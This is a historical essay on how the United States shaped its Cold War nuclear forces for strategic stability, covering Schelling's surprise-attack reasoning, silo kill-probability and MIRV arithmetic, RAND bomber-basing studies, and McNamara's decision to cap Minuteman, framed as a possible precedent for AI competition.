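# How the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory in the Cold War, and what that suggests for AI strategy

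## What it means to build nuclear forces for stability

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons, and neither fired one at the other. American governments had to decide whether to prepare to win a nuclear war, by destroying Soviet bombers and missiles before Moscow could use them, or to try to ensure that neither side ever saw a reason to start one. These aims conflict, because the weapons best suited to winning are also the ones most likely to frighten an opponent into striking first.

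Between the 1950s and the early 1990s, the United States passed up, capped or redesigned several weapons that might have helped it win, partly, officials said, because they risked provoking a war or an arms race. It held the Minuteman missile force to 1,000, gave up a nationwide missile defence by treaty in 1972, and in the 1980s proposed a single-warhead missile to replace missiles with many warheads. Throughout this period it also kept buying accurate missiles and planning attacks on Soviet forces, and some historians doubt that it showed much restraint. Writers on AI competition now cite the record as a precedent for how rivals might handle a dangerous technology.

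### Strikes, targets and kinds of stability

A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, usually meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. Counterforce targeting aims at the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and industry.

The disagreement behind these words dates to 1946, when the strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that atomic bombs were mainly a threat to cities, and that the ability to retaliate in kind mattered because it could prevent war. William Borden's *There Will Be No Time*, published a few weeks later, predicted a duel between air bases, won by whichever side destroyed the other's means of retaliation. Michael Gerson, whose history of the idea opens Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), credits Borden with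 identifying the central problem of the nuclear age (a surprise attack could destroy a country's nuclear forces) and Brodie with identifying one of its main remedies (an assured ability to retaliate).

Assured destruction is the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing a surprise attack. When both sides have it, each side's population is vulnerable to the other. Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy can do. Air Force general Glenn Kent studied it for the Pentagon, and according to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study covered offensive weapons, air and missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. A country with enough damage limitation has a war-winning capacity, meaning it can disarm the enemy or weaken the retaliation enough that a nuclear war could end on favourable terms. This is much harder to achieve than assured destruction,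 because a war-winning force has to find and destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons, while assured destruction requires only a modest number of weapons that the enemy cannot find.

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to spread the idea, recalled in a foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that the term came from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. Crisis stability depends on how tempted each side is to strike first when war seems near, and arms race stability on how much pressure each side feels to answer the other's new weapons with its own. One can exist without the other. Two small bomber fleets parked on open airfields might not set off an arms race, but each is an inviting target once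 war looks likely.

Governments have used the term far more loosely. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist writing in the same volume, describes three common senses, the broadest of which covers peaceful and harmonious relations generally. He prefers a narrow one, in which a crisis is stable if neither side feels pressure to use nuclear weapons out of fear that the other is about to. By his definition, an arms race is unstable only when that same fear drives the buildup. The narrow sense is the useful one for judging weapons, since governments can claim that almost any policy serves harmonious relations.

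### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25, by Gerson's figures, but American officials were preoccupied with the threat of a Soviet surprise attack. Schelling explained how such fear could itself be dangerous, first in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so. Either may then fire in self-defence, even though the other was considering shooting only for the same reason.

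Schelling then built a small game to test whether this spiral could trap two rational countries. Each country chooses to attack or hold back. If both hold back, there is peace and each gets 1. If both attack at once, each gets 0. If only one attacks, it gets *h* and its victim gets −*h*. Schelling set *h* at 0.5. Since 1 is more than 0.5, neither country has a reason to attack if it trusts the other to hold back.

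Now suppose there is some probability *P* that the other country will attack anyway, through irrationality or accident, or because it secretly prefers war. Attacking is then worth (1 − *P*)*h*, and holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Holding back remains the better choice as long as

*P* < 1 − *h*

If *h*, the value of surprise, is 0.5, peace holds until *P*, the chance that the other side will attack, reaches one half. If *h* is 0.9, a one in ten chance is enough to bring on war. If *h* is only 0.1, peace can hold despite a great deal of suspicion. Weapon design affects *P* somewhat, through accidents and false alarms, but it affects *h* far more, because *h* depends on how much of the other side's force an attack can destroy.

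Schelling's game did not produce the spiral he had started from. When the players are calculating, fear either stays harmless or immediately makes attack certain, and their guesses about what the other is thinking don't change that. He got gradual escalation only by assuming nervous players, who become more likely to shoot as they grow more frightened. The theory therefore describes a threshold for calm governments and a spiral for frightened ones, and nobody can be sure in advance which kind will be in office during a crisis.

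Schelling concluded in a footnote that, contrary to ordinary military instinct, a country can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business.

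### Weapons that make both sides safer

In Schelling's account, the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Equal arsenals do not ensure this. Two gunfighters in a Western are equally armed, but the one who draws first lives. The number of weapons that would survive an attack therefore matters more than the total number. For example, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

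The same reasoning reverses the usual moral ranking of weapons. A weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no reason to fire first, because it cannot destroy the enemy's missiles, and Schelling called it "profoundly defensive". A weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles and bombers on the ground is most useful before they launch, which tempts its owner to use it early and tempts the opponent to use its own forces before losing them. Schelling compared mutual vulnerability to the old practice of exchanging hostages, except that each side now holds the other's whole population hostage from a distance.

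Missile-carrying submarines were the clearest application. Schelling argued that if nobody could find them at sea, Americans should be glad for both sides to have adequate numbers of them, because a Soviet Union confident in its own submarines would have one less reason to shoot in a panic. He admitted that the Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, if only to learn how to hide its own, but suggested that it should hope the search would fail.

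Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin brought the argument into policy in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which grew out of a summer study in Massachusetts. They began by writing that the worst feature of the strategic weapons of the day was the enormous advantage they might give to the side that started a war. The superpowers were to some extent "trapped by our military technology", a phrase quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), an essay on Schelling's ideas. Schelling and Halperin saw arms control as military cooperation between enemies who share an interest in avoiding war, which might mean fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones. Members of the Kennedy administration had copies of the book within weeks of the inauguration.

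Schelling's companion article from 1960, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal *Dædalus* reprinted in 2005, asks which recent inventions both superpowers should wish undone. His candidates included missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles and, if anyone discovered one, a cheap method of finding submarines. He acknowledged that weapons are hard to judge this way because the answers keep changing. A reconnaissance satellite may warn a defender or give an attacker a list of targets. Submarines may be good at surviving an attack, or at getting close enough to launch one without warning. Experts will disagree about such questions, and by the time two governments agree on a rule, new evidence may have undermined the case for it.

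### How the design of a missile changes the incentive

For a missile in a silo (a concrete shaft built to withstand a nearby explosion) the question of survival comes down to a formula. The chance that one arriving warhead destroys one silo is

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*LR*/*CEP*)²)

*P* in this formula is the kill probability, not the probability of attack in Schelling's game. *LR*, the lethal radius, is the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the silo. It is larger for more powerful warheads and smaller for stronger silos. *CEP*, the circular error probable, measures accuracy as the radius of a circle around the target that contains half of the shots. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a teaching text, gives the formula for misses that scatter evenly in all directions in a bell-curve pattern. The formula assumes that a warhead destroys the silo if and only if it lands inside the lethal radius.

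If the lethal radius equals the *CEP*, the exponent is 1 and the silo has an even chance of surviving. Halving the *CEP* raises the exponent to 4 and the kill probability to 94 per cent. Achieving the same gain with a bigger explosion would take about eight times the yield, because the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. This is why arguments about whether American missiles were fit for a first strike so often focused on accuracy. A kill probability of 80 per cent requires a lethal radius about one and a half times the *CEP*. Neither quantity is known exactly, and *Probability Distributions for Weapon System Effectiveness*, a study in the US Department of Energy's archive, works out how uncertainty in both affects the result. The formula also requires an aim point, which an attacker does not have for a submarine on patrol.

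Stability depends on how many warheads each missile carries, as well as on their accuracy. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and that every warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Each missile could carry a single warhead, or it could carry ten that can hit separate targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

| | 1,000 missiles with one warhead each | 100 missiles with ten warheads each |
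|---|---|---|
| Attacker fires | 1,000 warheads, one per silo | 200 warheads (20 missiles), two per silo |
| Enemy missiles destroyed | 800 of 1,000 | 96 of 100 |
| Enemy warheads surviving | 200 | 40 |
| Warheads the attacker still holds | 0 | 800 |

With single-warhead missiles, the attacker uses all its warheads to destroy four-fifths of the opposing force, and then has none left against the 200 that survive. With ten-warhead missiles, it can fire two warheads at each silo. Each silo then has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, chance of surviving, provided that the first explosion does not interfere with the second warhead. The attacker uses 200 warheads to destroy 960, and keeps 800 against the other side's 40. The number of warheads and their accuracy are the same in both cases, but putting ten warheads in each silo makes the silo a more valuable target and lets each missile attack five silos.

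Schelling argued in 1960 that larger missile forces could be safer, but his arithmetic fails when each missile carries several warheads. He assumed that a country needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker would then need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, a lead that no country could hope to build unnoticed. These figures assume one warhead per missile. With ten on each, about 240 missiles could do what had required 2,400.

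Kent, DeValk and Thaler concluded in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988) that the types of weapons and their basing matter more for stability than the total number, and that reductions alone could make a first strike more tempting.

### Measuring the temptation

Forty surviving warheads could still destroy forty cities. No sane leader would accept that loss to win a war started outside a crisis. But a leader who believed the other side was about to attack would compare the likely outcome of striking first with that of striking second. Kent and David Thaler's *First-Strike Stability* (RAND, 1989) based an index on this comparison. The paper defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the make-up of the two forces gives the other a motive to launch first in a crisis.

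The calculation starts with an exchange like the one in the table. The analyst estimates what weapons would survive if one side attacked first, and how much damage they could do to the attacker's cities and industry. This gives the attacker's cost of striking first. Repeating the calculation with the other side attacking first gives the cost of being struck first. *Optimization of stability index versus first strike cost*, a later technical note, treats the index as the cost of striking first divided by the cost of being struck first. A ratio near 1 means that going first saves a country almost nothing, while a ratio near 0 means that going first might save it from most of the destruction.

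In the world of ten-warhead missiles, how tempting a first strike looks depends on a judgment about how much more harm 800 warheads would do than 40. If harm rose in proportion to the number of warheads, the ratio of harm from striking first to harm from waiting would be 40 divided by 800, or 0.05, and the pull to attack would be strong. Real damage does not rise in proportion, because the first 40 warheads would go to the largest cities. If they did half the harm that 800 could do, the ratio would be 0.5. In the world of single-warhead missiles, going first is plainly the worse choice, since the attacker faces 200 warheads and a country that waits faces an enemy with none left.

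By this method, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) described first-strike stability near the end of the Cold War as robust. It also found that nationwide missile defences built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode that stability. Acton objects that such models count only what is easy to count. They include the hardness of silos, the accuracy of missiles and the effect of interceptors, but omit emotion, bad advice and misread signals. He also thinks that a frightened government is more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt the great disarming strike that the models describe. A reassuring index is therefore necessary for safety in a crisis but far from sufficient.

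### The case against stability as a goal

According to Payne (2021), Cold War ideas about stability shared the expectation that mutual vulnerability to nuclear retaliation would reliably deter both sides. Critics attacked that expectation from two directions.

Some critics asked what happens if deterrence fails, whether through an accident, a false warning, or a leader who does not weigh costs as the theory assumes. They argued that a government that deliberately leaves its people exposed makes their lives depend on its enemy's good sense for as long as the weapons exist. If deterrence fails, that government can do nothing for its own citizens and can only kill foreign ones. These critics saw a defence that saves some cities, or a strike that destroys missiles still in their silos, as an ordinary duty of government, and they thought it perverse to call such measures "destabilizing".

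The main reply is that Kent's study of damage limitation found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American investment of this kind with a larger attack, for less money. That finding depended on the technology of the time, and a cheap and effective defence would overturn it. Even then, a problem would remain, because strikes on enemy missiles limit damage best when they come first.

Allies are the harder problem for defenders of stability. The United States had promised to protect Western Europe, including the enclave of West Berlin, against an alliance with larger conventional armies, and that promise depended on its willingness to use nuclear weapons. But if the Soviet Union could destroy American cities whatever Washington did, Moscow might doubt that an American president would start a nuclear war over Berlin. In *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, Builder (1978)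 argued that because the superpowers differed in their vital interests and conventional strength, the United States needed a credible and advantageous first strike more than the Soviet Union did, and that this capability would deter conflict more than invite it. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds that allies who lost faith in the American guarantee, especially West Germany, might have built their own nuclear weapons.

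Schelling's answer to the question about Berlin was what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Even if Moscow doubted that a president would deliberately choose suicide, it could still be deterred by knowing that a small war might slip out of everyone's control. In the summer of 1961, a few months after his book with Halperin appeared, Schelling advised Kennedy to plan for the use of nuclear weapons over Berlin as a "war of nerve", with detonations chosen for the message they would send. This approach may make the promise to defend allies credible, but it relies on the danger of uncontrolled escalation that stable forces are supposed to reduce. Neither Schelling's books nor American policy resolved that conflict.

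Strategists of the 1950s saw Pearl Harbor and the mobilizations of July 1914 as cases in which military machinery brought on or hastened a war. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues, however, that both wars grew out of political conflicts that statesmen understood, and that attacks unconnected to any such conflict are extremely rare. This argument counts against the view that well-designed missiles can keep the peace by themselves. It counts less against Schelling, who, as Acton notes, claimed only that badly designed forces could push an already strained relationship into war.

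### What counts as restraint

An American decision counts as an episode of restraint if the government declined or altered a feasible option and officials gave stability as one of their reasons. The option must have been feasible because giving up a weapon that engineers could not build, or that Congress would never have funded, is not restraint. Stability need only be one of the reasons because cost, rivalry between the armed services and domestic politics influenced nearly every large weapons decision of the period.

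The military's stated reasons for wanting a weapon are weaker evidence of its motives than they seem. In the late 1950s the Navy argued that missile submarines would remove the pressure to launch early in a crisis, because a president would not have to fear losing them by waiting. The argument was sound, but the Navy was also competing with the Air Force for money to build those submarines.

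## Protecting the forces that would strike back, 1954-1965

In the early 1950s the United States relied almost entirely on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range arm, for nuclear attack. These bombers could devastate the Soviet Union if they took off first, but a Soviet surprise attack would catch them in the open on a few dozen airfields, where one atomic bomb could wreck most of the planes on a base. Over the next decade American planners moved, hid and buried the country's nuclear forces, which made such an attack much less promising, though the same changes would also have helped a country that meant to fight and win.

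### The bomber bases

The main bomber, the B-47, could not reach the Soviet industrial heartland from the United States without refuelling. It could attack targets about 1,750 nautical miles from its base, and the heartland lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force planned to have about 1,600 B-47s by 1956, counting reconnaissance versions. It planned to keep most of them in the United States in peacetime and move them to about 70 overseas bases to fight when war began.

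In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to study the problem. The resulting report R-266, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), compared four ways of basing the same bombers.

| Basing system | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Fight from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Targets are close, but a small number of bombs could destroy most of the force |
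| Fight from overseas bases further back | Costs more to reach targets and is hardly any safer from atomic attack |
| Fly from the United States, refuelling only in the air | Much safer, but tankers consume most of the budget |
| Fly from the United States, refuelling on the ground overseas | Nearly as safe and far cheaper; the preferred system |

A 40-kiloton bomb, about twice as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the exposed aircraft on most bases. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, so warning would be short and bombers could rarely escape. A Soviet attack with 120 bombs could also destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers at bases in the United States, but less than 20 per cent if their crews had enough warning to fly them away.

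Ground refuelling would have kept the bombers out of danger for most of a war. A plane would stop at a forward base for only two or three hours, so an enemy who bombed that base would probably hit an empty runway. Refuelling only in the air would have kept bombers off those bases entirely, but Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that it would more than triple the cost of a campaign against Soviet industry.

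The Air Force brought many bombers home and used its overseas bases mainly for refuelling. R-266's influence on this change is less clear, because the report itself noted that Air Force plans were already moving in that direction. R-266 looked for the system with the greatest striking power, and ranked the alternatives by how cheaply they could destroy Soviet targets after absorbing an attack, not by how they would affect stability.

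### From the bases to the balance of terror

The weak point of this solution was its reliance on warning. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) pointed out that the planned defences would be useless against an intercontinental missile that arrived with almost no warning, and that the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade.

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) brought stability into the argument explicitly. It argued that if the United States had a large but unprotected bomber force, the enemy "could win if and only if he struck first", and would feel compelled to try. The report recommended some fifty measures to improve warning, speed up take-off, shelter aircraft and help the force recover after an attack. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence.

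Government panels were reaching similar conclusions. In 1955 a group of scientists led by James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, briefed President Eisenhower and his advisers. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records the physicist Lee DuBridge saying that SAC should ultimately operate from the United States while keeping its foreign bases. That August the Council called SAC's security vital to national policy and asked for a briefing on how vulnerable SAC was.

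The Gaither panel, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, began by studying how to protect civilians. It reported in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and gave its highest priority to protecting the bombers. It wanted perhaps 500 of them to be able to take off within the available warning time. It also called for dispersed airfields, blast shelters, hardened missile bases and earlier deployment of Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch from under water. As part of the same programme, it proposed raising the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and the number of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240, though most of the shorter-range missiles would go to exposed sites overseas.

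In its timetable, the panel judged that for the next year or two a surprise attack by either country in a quiet period might almost completely disarm the other. Schelling was analysing this instability at about the same time. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1976), which reprinted the report for Congress, noted in its foreword that Eisenhower neither endorsed nor carried out the panel's recommendations. It added that the "missile gap" the panel had warned of never appeared, and that the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen operational intercontinental missiles when the panel wrote.

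*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) brought the argument to a wider audience. It disputed most commentators' assumption that neither side could sanely attack once both had hydrogen bombs. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, wrote that attacking would be folly even for a country with 10,000 missiles facing an opponent with ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was taking the bombers' survival for granted. He calculated that even if all ten were dispersed and strongly sheltered, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack of that size.

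Surviving an attack was only one of six things a force had to do to retaliate. It also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets.

Wohlstetter thought Soviet leaders might take such a gamble if waiting looked worse, for instance if they were losing a smaller war, facing revolt in Eastern Europe or expecting an American attack. The Soviet Union had so few missiles that it could hardly have disarmed the United States with them. This weakens his case for urgency but does not affect his reasoning about what deters an attack.

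### How each kind of protection works

Dispersing bombers gives the attacker more places to hit. If 450 bombers share 10 bases, ten successful strikes can destroy them all. If they are spread evenly over 90 bases, ten strikes destroy 50 and leave 400. In *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, McMillan told the president that Soviet forces would have to hit about 40 targets to cripple American bombers, missiles and air defences, and that new bases would raise the number to about 140.

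However, the attacker can respond by building more missiles, usually for less money. Wohlstetter put the five-year cost of a heavy bomber squadron and its tankers at about $500 million, and the cost of a Soviet missile that might destroy it at $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would spend about ten times as much as the attacker.

Bombers on alert are kept ready to take off before an attack arrives. The Gaither panel wanted bombers able to leave within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base, and by 1960 SAC had about a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert. But a 15-minute alert would save few planes from a missile fired by a submarine close to the coast. Bombers already in the air need no warning, but flying is expensive. In 1956 the average SAC bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, so keeping a third of the force in the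 air would have required roughly eight times as much flying. SAC settled for about a dozen armed B-52s on continuous patrol from 1961. It ended the patrols in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material.

A silo makes the attacker's accuracy matter much more. Suppose a warhead can wreck parked aircraft three miles away but can destroy a missile in a silo only within half a mile, and half of the attacker's warheads land within two miles of their targets. By the formula for kill probability in the previous section, one warhead then has a 79 per cent chance of destroying the aircraft and a 4 per cent chance of destroying the missile. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying the missile, the attacker would need more than fifty warheads. RAND recognised in 1956 that shelters work because missiles are inaccurate. If half of the warheads land within half a mile instead,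 a single warhead has an even chance of destroying the missile, and the silo provides much less protection.

An attacker has no aim point for a submarine on patrol, so if two-thirds of the fleet is at sea, two-thirds of the missiles survive no matter how many warheads the attacker has. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. Wohlstetter considered Polaris especially good at surviving but doubted that it would do as well at the other hurdles to retaliation. An attack might cut its communications, and its small missiles could carry few decoys to confuse the defence. He also worried about the missiles' inaccuracy, because Soviet cities might build shelters. By Schelling's reasoning, this inaccuracy was reassuring because it meant that Polaris posed little threat to Soviet missiles in silos.

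### Missiles that could not wait

Some of the first American missiles had almost none of these protections. The United States placed 60 Thor missiles in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. They stood above ground, within easy reach of Soviet forces, and crews had to load liquid oxygen before launch because it could not be kept in the missile for long. The missiles would probably not have survived a Soviet attack, though the United States could have used them in an attack of its own. Wohlstetter warned that missiles close to the enemy that could not retaliate would suggest an intention to strike first, and "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war". He admitted that they helped to reassure nervous allies, which was much of the reason for sending them.

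Britain had announced before the Cuban missile crisis that the Thors would go, and they left in 1963. The Jupiters left Turkey as part of a bargain over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's officials had considered cancelling the Jupiters in 1961 but held back when the Turkish government objected. On 27 October 1962, when war seemed close, the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that they would leave Turkey within a few months. The administration kept the promise secret, removed the missiles by the following April and sent Polaris submarines to the Mediterranean in their place. The exchange replaced missiles that gave the Soviets a reason to strike first with missiles that did not have to be launched quickly, but the president's immediate purpose was to end the crisis.

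By 1965 the Air Force had also retired the intercontinental Atlas and Titan I missiles. They too used liquid oxygen, and crews had to raise even the silo-based ones to the surface before launch. Minuteman, which burned solid fuel and could launch from inside its silo, was faster, safer and much cheaper to maintain. Cost and reliability alone would have justified replacing the older missiles. The Air Force kept the larger Titan II, which could store its liquid fuel on board and also launch from inside its silo.

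### How much was enough

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, and his staff argued that the size of the American nuclear force should depend on how much of the Soviet Union it had to threaten, and that about 200 submarine-launched Polaris missiles would be enough. They called this finite deterrence. In principle, it would have removed one cause of the arms race. If the Soviet Union could not find the submarines, the United States would not have needed to respond when the Soviet Union built another hundred missiles aimed at American bases.

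Air Force officers had professional reasons to dislike a plan that would have made most of their bombers and missiles unnecessary. They also shared the general objections to leaving the country exposed, and added that a force aimed at cities would leave a president no response to a limited attack except mutual slaughter. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's response to Wohlstetter's article, opposed "minimum deterrence", as critics called the idea. It used Wohlstetter's point that only the surviving weapons count to argue that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal".

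Choosing a fixed number also posed a technical problem. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that about 60 would be needed if everyone had a strong blast shelter. On those figures, 200 missiles could threaten 40 such cities without shelters but only three with them. Building those shelters would have required the Soviet Union to dig on an enormous scale, so the objection justifies a margin above 200, but not an unlimited force. The Navy did not keep to its number. It eventually had 656 missiles on 41 submarines, while the Air Force kept its bombers and land-based missiles.

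Eisenhower sympathised with the idea of a limit. Donald Quarles, his Air Force secretary, argued in 1956 that deterrence required a sufficient force that could survive attack, whether or not it was larger than the Soviet one. A year earlier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower had said more bluntly that if missiles were the only means of waging war he would never wage it, and that the country should build a few as a threat, "but not 1000 or more". At the same meeting he agreed that American forces should "knock out" the Soviet bomber force first. He was discussing which targets came first once a war had begun, not calling for a surprise attack, but the remark shows that he expected American forces to attack Soviet ones as well as deter them.

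The Eisenhower administration's security policy, adopted in January 1955, explicitly rejected preventive war, meaning a peacetime attack to stop an enemy from growing stronger. Eisenhower thus passed up what may have been the country's best opportunity to win a nuclear war. The Gaither panel later judged that the United States could make a decisive nuclear attack and that Soviet bombers, if surprised in a quiet period, could not retaliate adequately.

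The war plan he left behind was much harder to reconcile with sufficiency. He wanted to stop the services from planning separate, overlapping attacks, and in 1960 planners in Omaha produced the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62. Most of its targets were military, with Soviet nuclear forces at the top of the list, but the same attack would also have struck cities and industry. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also reports an estimate of 104 million deaths in China.

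Part of this excess came from the planners' demand for certainty. Research by the historian David Rosenberg, cited by Unredacted, suggests that they sought as much as a 97 per cent chance of destroying each of the first 200 aim points. Two weapons that each have an 80 per cent chance of success give a combined chance of only 96 per cent, so the planner must assign a third. Applying that standard to hundreds of targets can require a very large number of weapons. Eisenhower later said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he approved it before leaving office.

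### Whether stability was the aim

Protecting its bases does not show whether the United States intended to deter an attack or to launch one. RAND observed in 1956 that even a preventive war would require a protected SAC, because the United States would have to deter a Soviet strike while it prepared its own. The choice of weapons is better evidence of motive. A government interested only in disarming the Soviet Union would not have put so much money into Polaris, which was too inaccurate to be much use against hardened targets. Nor would it have hurried to remove Thor and Jupiter. These decisions fit a policy of deterrence, but they are limited evidence for it because Minuteman added more striking power than the United States lost by removing the older missiles.

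Eisenhower refused to start a war while he held the advantage, and he resisted the Gaither panel's call for a much larger missile force. Both decisions are stronger evidence of restraint, but he had other reasons for them, including that he feared what military spending would do to the economy and believed a nuclear war would destroy free government at home even if the United States won it.

Like Schelling, Wohlstetter thought it safer for both sides to have protected forces, but the United States could protect only its own, and its war plans targeted the Soviet Union's. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen proposed an alternative to SIOP-62's opening attack. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum summarising his proposal, describes a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on Soviet intercontinental forces. Kennedy never ordered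 it. The idea was worth considering because Soviet long-range forces were still few and, like SAC's bombers when Wohlstetter began his study ten years earlier, poorly protected.

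## McNamara's rejection of a first-strike force and the limit of 1,000 Minuteman missiles

Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961, after an election campaign in which Democrats had warned of a missile gap. He recalled in a 1986 interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that within about a month he had concluded that the gap favoured the United States. By September he estimated that the Soviet Union had only 25 to 50 intercontinental missiles ready to launch, and he had no evidence that it was putting any of them in silos. This was a very favourable starting position for a government that wanted to be able to disarm the Soviet Union. The Air Force asked for 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1967. McNamara recommended 900, and the force eventually stopped at 1,000.

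McNamara explained his reasoning to President Kennedy in a top-secret draft memorandum that reached the White House shortly after 23 September 1961.

### A middle course between two extremes

McNamara recommended a force between two extremes he wanted to avoid, "minimum deterrence" and a "full first strike capability." Under minimum deterrence, the United States could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy most of Soviet urban society, but it could not strike back at Soviet military forces. A full first strike capability would allow the United States to attack first and leave the Soviet Union unable to do severe damage to American people and industry.

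McNamara rejected minimum deterrence on the usual grounds that it offered no way to limit the damage if deterrence failed and that it weakened the American promise to defend allies. Minimum deterrence closely resembled the Navy's finite deterrence.

McNamara wrote that a full first-strike capability was "almost certainly infeasible". The Soviets could defeat the attempt cheaply by building missile submarines, which the United States had no prospect of destroying in a sudden attack, or by scattering many missiles in silos. If each American missile had an even chance of destroying a silo, an attacker would need four to be about 94 per cent sure of success, so each missile the Soviets buried could force the United States to buy four. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Pentagon analysts had told McNamara in his first week in office that they doubted attacks on Soviet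 forces could reliably prevent unacceptable damage to the United States, even if it struck first.

McNamara also warned that the attempt would put the Soviets in a position they "would be likely to consider intolerable", and so risk provoking an arms race. He later argued that a frightened Soviet government might fire first in a crisis, but he did not make that argument here. His last reason was that a first-strike force would use up money the country needed for its theatre forces, which would fight a war in Europe or Asia.

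McNamara recommended a force that could respond to a Soviet attack by striking bomber bases and missile sites, while keeping protected missiles in reserve to threaten Soviet cities. If the most likely estimates of Soviet forces were right, he expected this force to give the United States "a substantial military superiority" even after the attack.

### What the larger force would have bought

McNamara compared how his own force and the one the Air Force and Navy wanted would perform in 1967. The calculations used a list of 1,350 to 2,200 Soviet targets, 200 of them in cities. The percentages below are the median estimates.

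| | McNamara's force | Services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles in silos | 900 | 2,300 |
| All long-range missiles, including Polaris | 1,887 | 3,569 |
| Weapons on alert | 4,180 | 5,890 |
| Industrial floor space destroyed in Soviet cities | 79% | 79% |
| Bomber bases destroyed | 94% | 99% |
| Unprotected ICBM sites destroyed | 82% | 97% |
| ICBM silos destroyed | 7% | 25% |

The services' plan would have added about $10 billion over five years to McNamara's $31 billion. It would not have increased the damage to Soviet cities, because the smaller force's weapons were already assigned to cities first. The planners allowed for 400 to 1,100 Soviet silos. With 750, the middle of that range, the larger force would have destroyed about 190 missiles instead of about 50. More than 560 would have survived, along with any submarines at sea.

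McNamara concluded that the extra weapons would bring "strongly diminishing returns" and destroy very little more. His own figures support this for cities but only partly for military targets. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the larger force would have destroyed 78 per cent of the airfields to which Soviet bombers might disperse, while his would have destroyed 7 per cent. For unprotected missile sites, the figures were 97 per cent and 43 per cent. An Air Force officer who planned for the worst case could have used those numbers to argue for more missiles.

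The comparison also doesn't show how well either force would have done in an American surprise attack. To test whether his force was adequate, McNamara assumed that the Soviets struck first, with little warning, against American forces on ordinary peacetime alert. On that assumption, 1,400 more Minutemen were a poor investment for retaliation. His argument that a first strike with them would fail relied instead on submarines and silos that he expected the Soviets to build. In 1961 the Soviets had about 20 missile submarines, which had to surface to fire, and no silos that he knew of.

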